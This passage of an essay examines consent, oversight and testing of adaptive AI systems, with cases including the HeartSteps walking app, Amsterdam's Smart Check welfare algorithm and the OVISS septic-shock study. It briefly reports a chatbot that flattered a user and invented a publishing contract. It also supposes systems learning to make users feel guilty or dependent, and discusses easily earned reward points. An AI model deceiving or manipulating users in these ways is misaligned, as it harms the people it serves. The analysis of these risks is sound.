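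The simulation does show that a team could miss the problem if it watched only the reward. The simulated person earned more reward with the AI than without it, because the AI had raised the value of the option she kept choosing. To check for this in real users, a provider could withhold recommendations from a random group and, a year later, compare how many different activities those users and the others still did.

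## Obtaining consent and authority

Someone who agrees to use a learning system accepts behaviour that nobody can fully describe yet, because it will depend partly on how she responds. The usual rules for valid consent were developed for treatments such as operations and pills, which stay much the same after the patient has agreed. A patient who agrees to a hip replacement, for example, knows roughly what the surgeon will do.

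### Five conditions for valid consent

Consent to treatment normally counts only if the doctor discloses the important facts and the patient understands them, has the mental capacity to decide, decides voluntarily, and can withdraw later. A system that keeps changing makes each of these conditions harder to meet.

The makers of HeartSteps, the walking app, could tell participants what the algorithm would try to increase and how it would learn, but not how many prompts they would get in the tenth week, because that depended on what happened in the first nine. A participant's understanding can also go out of date. She may still think the app prompts her at lunchtime long after it has moved most of its prompts to the evening.

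People can lose the capacity to consent while a system is still running. A man who sets up a medication assistant in the early stages of dementia may no longer be able to agree to changes in the assistant by the time they happen. Consent can also become less voluntary. An insurer's discount puts some pressure on members from the start, and a system rewarded for keeping them active might add to it by learning to make them feel guilty so that they are less likely to quit.

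A person has to notice a change before she can object to it, even when the system is an app on her phone and withdrawing seems easy. Leaving also may not undo what the system has learned from her. HeartSteps learned separately for each person, but participants in the toothbrushing trial shared one model, so one person's data could keep influencing other people's prompts after she left.

### A fixed rule, a range or repeated consent

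One solution is to ask for consent to a fixed rule. If HeartSteps had a 30 per cent chance of sending a prompt at each of its 450 decisions, a user would get about 135 prompts, and she could decide whether she wanted that many. But the app could then never adapt to her.

She could instead agree to a range. The app's limits of 10 and 80 per cent allow anything from 45 to 360 prompts on average, so she should agree only if she could put up with 360, or four a day. A cap of 40 per cent would reduce the maximum to 180 and make her consent more specific, but leave the app less room to learn.

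Medicine already accepts some forms of consent that cover later decisions. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, mention broad consent to storing tissue for research, and repeat prescriptions for chronic conditions. Patients don't agree afresh each time, yet bioethicists generally think these practices respect their autonomy. The comparison is limited, because a repeat prescription is for the same tablet, whereas a learning system can change what it does. Setting a range for the system's actions also restricts only what its designers thought to include. For example, a cap on the number of prompts doesn't restrict their tone.

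The third approach is to ask for consent again after certain changes, and its effect depends heavily on what counts as a change. Suppose an app starts by sending a user 10 prompts a week and sends 10 per cent more each week. A rule that requires new consent when the number rises by more than 25 per cent from one week to the next will never apply, although after ten weeks the user will be getting 26 prompts a week. If the rule instead compares each week's number with the level the user last agreed to, it will apply after three weeks.

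People who are asked too often soon learn to tap "yes" without reading. A sensible compromise is to let the app learn freely within a narrow range and ask again only about bigger changes, such as a new goal, a new kind of action or a new owner. The HeartSteps researchers' decision to aim for "commitment to being active" instead of step counts would be one such change.

### A disclosure for the walking app

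A notice for an app like HeartSteps might read as follows:

> This app will either suggest a short walk or stay silent, five times a day, at times you choose. It can't set exercise targets or change your treatment. It is designed to increase the steps your wristband counts in the next half hour. It doesn't measure your health, and we don't know whether it will lower your blood pressure. In an earlier trial, each walking suggestion added 59 steps on average, and the effect shrank over time. The app adjusts to your data every night, so we can't tell you now how it will behave in two months. We expect you to get between 45 and 360 suggestions over 90 days. Some will come when the app predicts they won't help you. These help us learn, and later users may benefit from them more than you do. The app records your location and steps, and our research team can see both. It can't detect whether you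 are ill or the pavement is icy, so we ask you to ignore it whenever a walk seems unwise. We will ask you again before we change the app's goal or let it do anything new. You can pause it or leave at any time without affecting your medical care. If you leave, we will stop collecting data but keep what we already have.

The second paragraph is the one a company would most want to cut and the one people are most likely to misunderstand. The team could check each person's understanding by asking what the app tries to increase. Anyone who answers "my health" hasn't understood the paragraph. An insurer would also have to add what it hopes to gain and whether members who leave lose their discount.

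### Patients who can't answer

Notice doesn't help a patient who is unconscious, so doctors usually ask a relative or another surrogate what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgement. Howard et al. cite studies with hypothetical cases in which surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly only 54 to 68 per cent of the time, when guessing would have been right half the time. Many surrogates also find the responsibility very stressful. Written instructions made in advance would help, but decades of campaigning for them have had limited success.

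In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a formal proposal for a statistical predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, their values and the treatments they would want, and use the answers to estimate what a similar patient would want. Critics objected that this treats her as a sample of her age group and religion. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, therefore proposed a version that draws on the patient's own words:

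1. Developers collect material by or about her, such as emails, health records, questionnaires and interviews, with her permission if she can still give it.
2. They train a language model further on this material, so that its answers reflect her values.
3. Someone describes her medical situation to the model and asks which treatment she would prefer.
4. Her surrogate and doctors weigh the prediction with everything else they know, and make the decision.

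The model could also give reasons for its prediction. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example in which the model cites an email from 1990. In the email, a man described a friend's father who couldn't communicate after a stroke, and said he would never want to live like that himself. The aim is to find the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if she might have picked a different one. If she used to refuse injections only because needles terrified her, the model shouldn't rule out a drip.

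Nobody has shown that this works. As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not yet finished or formally tested a prototype. *Patient preference predictors revisited* notes that no clinic had adopted any preference predictor in the 18 years since the original proposal.

The nearest evidence comes from a simpler system. Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They built one model from demographic facts, another from data typical of health records and a third from more detailed information about personal preferences. All three predicted participants' choices more accurately than their own partners did, and the highest accuracy was 70.6 per cent.

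An accuracy of 70.6 per cent would mean 294 wrong predictions per 1,000 patients, compared with 320 from surrogates who were right 68 per cent of the time. This is only a small improvement over the best surrogates. Accuracy is also hard to judge without knowing how many people want resuscitation. If 65 per cent did, always guessing "yes" would be right 65 per cent of the time. The study also covered a single yes-or-no question, whereas real cases often involve several treatments and uncertain odds.

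Earp and colleagues put more hope in an experiment that used two-hour interviews to build simulations of 1,052 people. The simulations matched participants' answers to a general social survey about 85 per cent as well as the participants matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later. The actual match rate is lower than 85 per cent because people don't repeat all their answers. If they repeat 80 per cent, for example, the simulations match 0.85 × 80, or 68 per cent. The survey also wasn't about medical treatment.

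People's wishes change too. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. This limits how well surrogates or software can predict what a patient would want. Software predictors are also hard to improve, because a patient who dies can't say whether the prediction was right.

### Whether a correct prediction respects autonomy

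Annoni (2024) argues in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* that respecting a patient's autonomy takes more than giving her the "right" treatment, so even a perfect predictor of her preferences might not be enough. In his view, people exercise autonomy by making choices themselves, and an unconscious patient isn't making any. He adds that if acting on someone's presumed values were enough, a doctor could secretly give a competent patient a placebo whenever the doctor reasonably assumed she would prefer it.

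Earp and colleagues reply that a competent patient's own decision comes first, and deceiving her undermines it. An unconscious patient has no current decision to undermine, so doctors should follow her written instructions if she left any, and otherwise what they can learn of her values. This respects her former autonomy better than relying only on other people's views of what is good for her.

This answers the placebo argument. The two sides are also closer than they first appear. Earp and colleagues agree that respecting autonomy means more than satisfying preferences, and Annoni accepts that a predictor could honour a patient's identity and relieve her family. But Annoni is still right that a prediction is evidence about what someone would choose and doesn't authorise anything, so a coaching app that could predict its user's answers with 95 per cent accuracy would still have to ask her.

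Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion that the predictor could draft a person's advance instructions while she is well, for her to correct and approve. This avoids the problem because she would have made the decision herself. Her corrections would also show how accurate the predictor was.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Some people can consent in theory but can't realistically refuse. Someone who needs welfare benefits to pay the rent will accept whatever conditions come with the application. Amsterdam faced this problem with Smart Check, an algorithm that screened welfare applications for signs that they might be wrong. It is an unusually well-documented case of a government trying to use such software fairly, although it didn't serve the applicants' own goals and none of them had asked for it. Unlike HeartSteps, it also didn't keep learning after the city had trained it on old cases.

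Caseworkers normally decide which applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam hoped that Smart Check would flag fewer people and find more real errors. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection. So some applicants might have benefited, mainly by avoiding a pointless investigation or a demand for repayment.

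The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. Its designers chose a type of model whose workings staff could follow.

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, opposed it. After three meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It said that processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the council also objected to the use of age and to the lack of democratic control.

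The city removed age and some other variables, then continued with the project. The recipients' representatives could therefore influence the design but couldn't refuse the system. Elected city councillors heard about the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.

### Four ways to measure fairness

According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the first version of the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of four measures and Dutch applicants worse by the fourth.

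| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The measures conflict because the groups had different records. The figures imply that investigators judged about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants in this data, and 60 per cent of the others, to have something worth investigating. If a model wrongly flagged 15 in every 100 people in each group and caught 60 per cent of the real cases, it would correctly flag 28 of every 100 Dutch applicants and 36 of every 100 others. So 35 per cent of its flags would be wrong for the Dutch group and 29 per cent for the other.

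Amsterdam chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The choice was reasonable, but it was a moral one, and the people who would bear the burden had already asked the city to stop.

To reduce the gap, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other cases. The gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, warned that the model might still be unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

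The team also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### The pilot and its end

In spring and summer 2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that it increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking the right cases. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, the opposite of the first model's bias.

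The model flagged too many people, probably because its threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. The threshold would have been easy to raise. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it could have been chance. If half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time.

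The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which would make any improvement hard to check. According to both accounts, the city couldn't rule out discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge, stopped the project in November 2023, after it had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

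The city set a condition, tested it and stopped when the system failed, which is how a pilot should work. But it went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits and hadn't applied. Such a system would at least have worked towards something its subjects wanted, and they could have ignored its letters.

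### What European law lets people demand

Where people can't refuse, their protection has to come from the law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. A loan refusal qualifies, but a prompt to go for a walk almost certainly doesn't. The article allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented.

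A city government can rarely rely on consent. The GDPR's preamble says that people are unlikely to consent freely when there is a clear imbalance of power, and gives public authorities as an example.

Organisations often avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Amsterdam had relied on a similar arrangement. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for Smart Check, says there was no automated decision-making because one employee checked each flag, another investigated and a third decided. If the first employee had sent nearly every flag on for investigation, a court might now ask whether the software had decided whom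 to investigate. For Article 22 to apply, the court would also have to find that an investigation affects a person seriously enough.

Someone who faces a decision under Article 22 can demand:

- confirmation that software made it, with meaningful information about its logic and likely consequences
- an intelligible explanation of how it used her data (in February 2025 the Court ruled that a bare formula isn't enough)
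- a review by a person, a chance to give her side and a way to contest the result

The last set of rights applies when the organisation relies on a contract or on consent. If it relies on a law, that law has to provide its own safeguards. A learning system's refusal can be hard to explain because the system may have changed by the next day. A provider that wants to explain the decision must keep a copy of each version.

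Such rights may do little to persuade people to accept AI decisions. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly, and benefit recipients still rejected the use of AI in welfare decisions. A right of appeal is still useful to people who distrust the system.

The rules may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments that would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The package would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize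 Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), and the existing article applies until they produce a law.

### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and doctors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in another person's interest. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) calls for a similar duty for conversational AI, which currently has none. An assistant would have to put the user's interests ahead of engagement, keep the user's information private and disclose conflicts of interest. For example, an assistant on a platform funded by payday lenders would have to disclose that funding to a user who asked about small-business loans.

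One objection is that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty. Erickson replies that the duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy the assistant. Another objection is that a loyal assistant might become overbearing. He thinks it should warn a user about the risks of vaping but still answer her questions. He admits it's hard to say which harms it should prevent.

Such a duty would fill a gap in consent. Nobody can disclose what a learning system will do next year, but a company can promise whose interests it will serve. This is partly why patients let doctors adjust a treatment without approving every step. The duty wouldn't replace consent, because a fiduciary needs the client's agreement to benefit at her expense. The HeartSteps team would therefore still need permission to send prompts that mainly help later users.

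A duty of loyalty would be harder to enforce against software than against a lawyer who takes a bribe. A system can drift towards its owner's interests without anyone intending it, as when an assistant trained to increase renewals learns to make its users feel unable to cope alone. A court would have to decide whether the company should have noticed. The duty also fits badly where an organisation has obligations to several groups. A welfare office has to be fair to applicants and careful with taxpayers' money, so it can't be loyal to applicants in the way their own lawyers are.

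### When the system has shaped the choice

All of this assumes that a person's "yes" is her own. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, doubts this for big decisions such as choosing a career. In terms Ji borrows from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, people *opt* when they knowingly make a choice that will change them and that they can't easily undo, and *drift* when small steps commit them to a path before they realise it. An AI system can rank careers, make one look realistic and draw up a plan for it before the user has worked out what she wants. She then agrees to the plan and feels she has opted, although she has mostly drifted.

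In one of Ji's examples, a security guard in Guangdong spent months discussing his poems with a chatbot. It praised them, invented a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to a meeting that never took place. In another, a student chooses computer science because AI makes it look valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs she hopes to get.

Neither example supports the argument very well. The chatbot told the guard falsehoods, which ordinary rules against deception cover. The student's problem is an uncertain job market, which would trouble her even if she had never asked an AI for advice. Ji accepts that parents, teachers and markets shape everyone's ambitions, but argues that AI closes off options faster and makes the result look more settled. That is plausible, but Ji offers no measurements, and an assistant may open up more options than it closes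 for someone who knows no engineers or lawyers.

The argument is stronger against repeated consent, because by then the system may have influenced the person's answer. Bob, whom a recommendation system turned into a conspiracy theorist, would gladly renew his consent every year. A provider could show him what he said he wanted when he joined and some of what the system had stopped recommending, then have someone with no stake in his answer ask whether he still consents. He might still say yes, and overruling him would be paternalism. Not every influence makes consent worthless, since people can consent to working with a teacher or a therapist, who also influences them.

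Ji's remedies mostly add to people's options rather than override their choices. Systems should make clear what they can't predict and account for how little room for error some users have. Institutions should keep records of the assumptions behind their recommendations and help people return to paths they abandoned because of bad advice. For the student, that might mean a funded chance to change courses, though whoever paid for it would probably want proof that she chose computer science because of the advice.

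## Testing on records and in trials

People can't give useful consent to a system unless someone can tell them how well it is likely to work. But letting it learn on patients to find that out could seriously harm them.

Septic shock shows how serious a learning system's mistakes can be. A severe infection drives the patient's blood pressure dangerously low, and 30 to 40 per cent of patients die. Doctors usually start with norepinephrine, a drug that tightens the blood vessels, and may add a second drug, vasopressin. Guidelines don't settle when to add it. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes VASSPR, a randomised trial of two simple rules for starting vasopressin. The researchers calculated that about 2,050 patients would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5.4 percentage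 points in death rates. If a system learning from scratch chose an option that much worse for 1,000 patients, 54 more of them would die.

A randomised trial also gives some patients the worse treatment, but Peltan and colleagues chose two rules that both fell within doctors' usual practice. An untrained system would try things that no doctor would. Even harmless mistakes limit learning, because people who find an app annoying may delete it, as Gazi and colleagues point out.

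Developers therefore usually work through a series of tests, starting with the ones that put nobody at risk.

| Stage | What the system does | What the stage can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Treats simulated people | Any reaction the designers left out of their model |
| Old records | Says what it would have done for past patients | Hidden reasons for the doctors' choices |
| Silent running | Makes recommendations on live data that staff don't see | The effects of its advice |
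| Randomised trial | Advises or decides for a group chosen by chance | Rare and long-term harms |
| Gradual release | Serves a growing share of people | Small changes in the average, unless some people stay on the old system |

A simulation's results depend on its assumptions. In the toothbrushing project, for example, the team had to guess when prompts would start to tire people. Old records describe real patients, but their doctors chose the treatments, and the new rule would often have led to different ones.

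### Judging a new rule from old records

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a new policy would have done from records of decisions made under another. One common method, weighted importance sampling, relies on patients whose doctors happened to do what the new rule recommends. It gives each patient a weight:

*w* = [π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) / *d*(*a*₁ | *s*₁)] × … × [π(*a*_T | *s*_T) / *d*(*a*_T | *s*_T)]

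Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the new rule would take action *a* in state *s*, *d*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the doctors would take it, and *T* is the number of decisions. The estimated result of the new rule is a weighted average of the patients' outcomes *G*:

*V* = Σ *w*ᵢ*G*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Suppose a rule makes one firm recommendation in each of two hours, and the records contain four patients. An outcome of 1 means the patient survived.

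| Patient | Doctors followed the rule? | Chance that they would | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both hours | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| B | Both hours | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 | 5 | 0 |
| C | Both hours | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| D | First hour only | – | 0 | 1 |

Only one in five patients like B gets this treatment, so B counts as five patients. The estimated survival rate under the rule is (2.5 + 0 + 2.5) / 10, or 50 per cent, compared with the 75 per cent who actually survived. The older version of the method divides by the number of patients instead of the total weight. If B had survived, it would have given a survival rate of 10 / 4, or 250 per cent. Dividing by the total weight keeps the estimate from exceeding 100 per cent but introduces some bias.

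If B had survived, the estimate in the table would have been 100 per cent instead of 50. This sensitivity gets much worse as the number of decisions grows. If doctors have a 50 per cent chance of matching the rule each hour, the chance that they match it for ten hours is 1 in 1,024, and a patient whose treatment does match has a weight of 1,024. Out of 10,000 patients, the estimate would depend on about ten. Agreement is usually higher, because in most hours neither the doctors nor the rule would change the treatment. But even with 95 per cent agreement each hour, only about 1 patient in 470 would have treatment that matched the rule for five days.

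Analysts can check for this with the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*². If one matching patient has a weight of 1,024 and 19 others have a weight of 20 each, the 20 records are worth fewer than two equally weighted ones.

The doctors' probabilities are also estimates. If the true chance of a match is 60 per cent each hour and the analyst's model gives an estimate of 50 per cent, the weight after ten hours is about six times too large.

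### The OVISS study

The best-known recent use of these methods in intensive care is OVISS. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) reported it in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, published in the medical journal *JAMA*. They trained a reinforcement learning model on the records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, the model chose whether to start vasopressin in a patient already on norepinephrine. The researchers then tested its rule on another 628 patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients in three other datasets, covering 227 US hospitals.

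The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review for intensive care doctors, lists the points in the reward:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Patient dies | −20 |
| Patient survives another hour | +1 |
| Score for organ failure falls within six hours | +3 |
| Lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen, falls within six hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure recovers to the target within four hours | +1 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls within four hours | +1 |

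In the three outside datasets, 87 per cent of patients would have received vasopressin under the rule, while doctors gave it to 31 per cent. Patients would have started it at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 under the doctors. The rule's average reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95 per cent interval 15 to 52). In the 628 California patients alone, the estimated gap was 15 points (interval −48 to 129).

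A higher reward score doesn't necessarily mean fewer deaths, so Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared deaths in hospital. The adjusted odds of death were lower when doctors had acted as the rule recommended (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent interval 0.73 to 0.91). In a group in which 40 per cent would otherwise die, that would mean about 35 per cent dying.

Saving five patients in every hundred would be remarkable for a drug that hospitals already stock, but the reward gives some reason for doubt. The Bottom Line points out that a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours earns 24 points, the same as one who dies after 44 hours (44 points for survival minus 20 for death). Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, add that small rewards can accumulate over many hours until they outweigh the penalty for death.

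The point for reducing norepinephrine is especially easy to earn because vasopressin raises blood pressure by another route, so doctors can cut the norepinephrine whether or not the patient is more likely to live. According to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, two large randomised trials, VASST and VANISH, confirmed that vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine but found no overall reduction in deaths. In OVISS, the rule also scored better on the mortality part of the reward alone, so the easy points can't fully explain its better score.

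The result also depended on how the model was set up. The link with lower mortality stopped being statistically significant when the researchers gave each part of the reward equal weight, or when they used two-hour instead of one-hour steps. When they gave distant rewards somewhat less weight, the odds ratio changed to 0.91, with an interval that included 1, the value for no effect.

### How a useless rule could look good

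Confounding occurs when something affects both the treatment people get and how they fare, so that the treatment seems to cause a difference it didn't make. It could produce the whole OVISS result, as an invented example shows. Suppose vasopressin has no effect on survival. Of 1,200 patients, half have a quick team that gives antibiotics early and half have a slow team. Of the quick teams' patients, 30 per cent die, compared with 45 per cent of the slow teams' patients. The quick teams also watch their patients more closely, and in 400 of their 600 patients they start vasopressin when the rule would. The slow teams do so in only 200 of theirs.

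| | Quick teams | Slow teams | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors matched the rule | 400 patients, 120 deaths | 200 patients, 90 deaths | 210 of 600 (35%) |
| Doctors didn't match it | 200 patients, 60 deaths | 400 patients, 180 deaths | 240 of 600 (40%) |

The odds ratio is (0.35 / 0.65) / (0.40 / 0.60), or 0.81. An analyst who knew which team treated each patient could correct for that. Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences between patients, such as blood pressure and organ failure, but Murray and colleagues note that the data left out antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection.

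Confounding can also hide a benefit. Doctors tend to add vasopressin when a patient is getting worse, which makes the drug look harmful. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined one of the datasets that OVISS used. In that dataset, 54 per cent of patients who got vasopressin early died, compared with 38 per cent of those on norepinephrine alone. Adjusting for how ill the patients were reduced the difference to 1.6 percentage points, with a wide margin of error in both directions.

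Kalimouttou and colleagues ran three kinds of check for this problem. They first calculated an E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result away. It came to 1.46, meaning that the factor would have to change both the chance of matching the rule and the chance of death by at least 46 per cent. The team in the invented example is a strong enough factor, since quick teams match the rule twice as often and slow teams' patients die 1.5 times as often. By the same formula, a hidden factor with a value of about 1.27 would be enough to make the interval include no effect. Murray and colleagues conclude that fairly small unrecorded differences could matter.

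They then added information about the hospital and intensive care unit, which gave an odds ratio of 0.87 in the largest dataset, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01. This still suggests a benefit, though less clearly.

Finally, they looked for effects that shouldn't exist. Matching the rule didn't predict whether patients died in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered hour. This is reassuring about the calculations but provides almost no evidence about confounding, because patients with slow teams would die more often in both odd and even hours. In a better test, they checked whether a crude rule, vasopressin for everyone two hours after shock began, would also look beneficial. It didn't, so the method doesn't make every rule that favours early treatment look beneficial.

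These checks can't make up for missing records. Doctors gave vasopressin to 2,362 of the patients for whom the rule recommended it, but they started it at the recommended hour for only 338. More than 6,000 other patients for whom the rule recommended the drug never got it. The researchers needed to know whether those patients would have lived longer with it, and the records can't show that. OVISS made a good case for running a trial, which its researchers called for.

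### What trials have added

Murray and colleagues cite pooled results from earlier randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. Patients given these drugs had 0.95 times the risk of death of other patients, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. Those trials didn't test fitting the timing to each patient, so OVISS could still have found something they did not show.

VASSPR came closer to testing this question. Its 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated monthly between starting vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reached 0.1 and waiting until it reached 0.4. Each hospital was randomly assigned which rule to use first. Doctors could override the rule for any patient. An independent board reviewed safety every six months and could have recommended stopping the trial early.

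Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reported in October that researchers at Intermountain Health, the hospital group behind the trial, had found no improvement in survival from giving vasopressin earlier. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reported the same conclusion in November. This counts against the simplest reading of OVISS, that doctors should start the drug sooner in most patients. It doesn't refute the OVISS rule, which also used lactate, organ failure and the time since shock began. The trial may also have been slightly too small. If 33 per cent of patients would otherwise die, an odds ratio of 0.81 means a fall in mortality of about 4.5 percentage points, but Peltan and colleagues had planned for a fall of 5.4.

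The OVISS rule itself still needs a trial. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* says the researchers plan to use the model in real clinical settings. DecenTrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* describes a 300-patient pilot at the Cleveland Clinic in which software assigns patients to early or standard treatment based on norepinephrine dose rather than a learned rule.

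Any such trial should look for side effects, which the OVISS reward counted only if they affected survival or the other measures. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) found that, at one hospital, 9 of 19 patients who got vasopressin earlier than the local protocol allowed developed a new irregular heartbeat, compared with 5 of 38 who should have had it but didn't. These groups are small and the same confounding could explain the difference, but a trial could settle whether giving vasopressin earlier causes irregular heartbeats.

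The OVISS model had finished learning before anyone tested it. A team testing a system that would otherwise keep learning can freeze it, but then the trial gives no evidence about later versions. If the team lets it learn, the result averages its performance over the early weeks, when it had learned little, and the later weeks.

### Whether the walking app had learned anything

Even when a system learns during a trial, its apparent discoveries may be due to chance. HeartSteps, the walking app, chose its prompts partly at random, so two identical users could have different histories. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for telling real personalisation from chance.

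One trial had usable data for 63 of its 91 users. For 18 of them, the algorithm's prediction of whether prompts helped was the same on at least nine days in ten. That consistency alone doesn't show that the app had personalised itself to those 18 people.

The researchers first checked whether the result could be due to chance, as the toothbrushing team later did. They simulated the whole trial 500 times as if prompts made no difference, giving each simulated user the random ups and downs of a real user's step counts. In about 20 per cent of these simulations, the count of firm conclusions was more extreme than the real trial's 18, which could therefore easily have been chance.

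Splitting the combined count gave a clearer answer. The algorithm had decided that prompts helped 17 of the 18 users, and none of the 500 simulated trials produced that many. It had decided against prompts for one user, fewer than in any simulated trial. So it had probably learned that prompts worked for many people. Ghosh and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and they made the split after seeing the combined count, but that timing is unlikely to explain a result more extreme than all 500 simulations.

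Learning that prompts nearly always help a person is only modest personalisation, because always prompting that person would work just as well. The researchers therefore also tested whether the algorithm had learned *when* to prompt.

| What the algorithm could use | Users for whom it seemed to matter | More than chance would produce? |
|---|---|---|
| How variable the user's steps were at that time of day | 39 of 60 | Yes |
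| Whether she was at home or work, or elsewhere | 7 of 12 | Yes |
| How much she had been using the app | 4 of 43 | No |

The team had expected app use to be helpful and, without the simulations, might have kept that measure unchanged in the next version. The method tests only what the algorithm learned about step counts, not whether users became healthier.

### Silent running and gradual release

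Running a system silently beside staff reveals problems that tests on old records miss. OVISS, for instance, averaged all the measurements taken within each hour. A live system deciding at two o'clock wouldn't yet have the average for the hour from two to three, and a blood result might arrive even later. A few weeks of silent running would show how often the recommendation changed once the missing figures came in. It can't show whether doctors would spot unsafe advice, which needs a separate test. A learning system also can't learn properly from a silent run, because it receives only the results of what the doctors did.

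After a successful trial, a hospital group can release the system gradually to look for harms too rare for the trial to detect. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000, it needs to use the system for about 3,000 patients. If the group treats 1,000 eligible patients a week and uses the system for 5 per cent of them, that takes 60 weeks. At 50 per cent it takes six weeks, but ten times as many people are exposed each week. It makes sense to start small, while gross errors are still likely, and then expand fairly quickly. The group must also wait for outcomes, so if it judges the system by deaths within 28 days, each stage has to continue for at least four weeks after its last admission.

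With a learning system, the group should keep a random share of patients, perhaps a tenth, on the last version that passed testing. Otherwise the group can't tell whether a rise in deaths came from something the system learned or from a bad winter.

### Approving changes in advance

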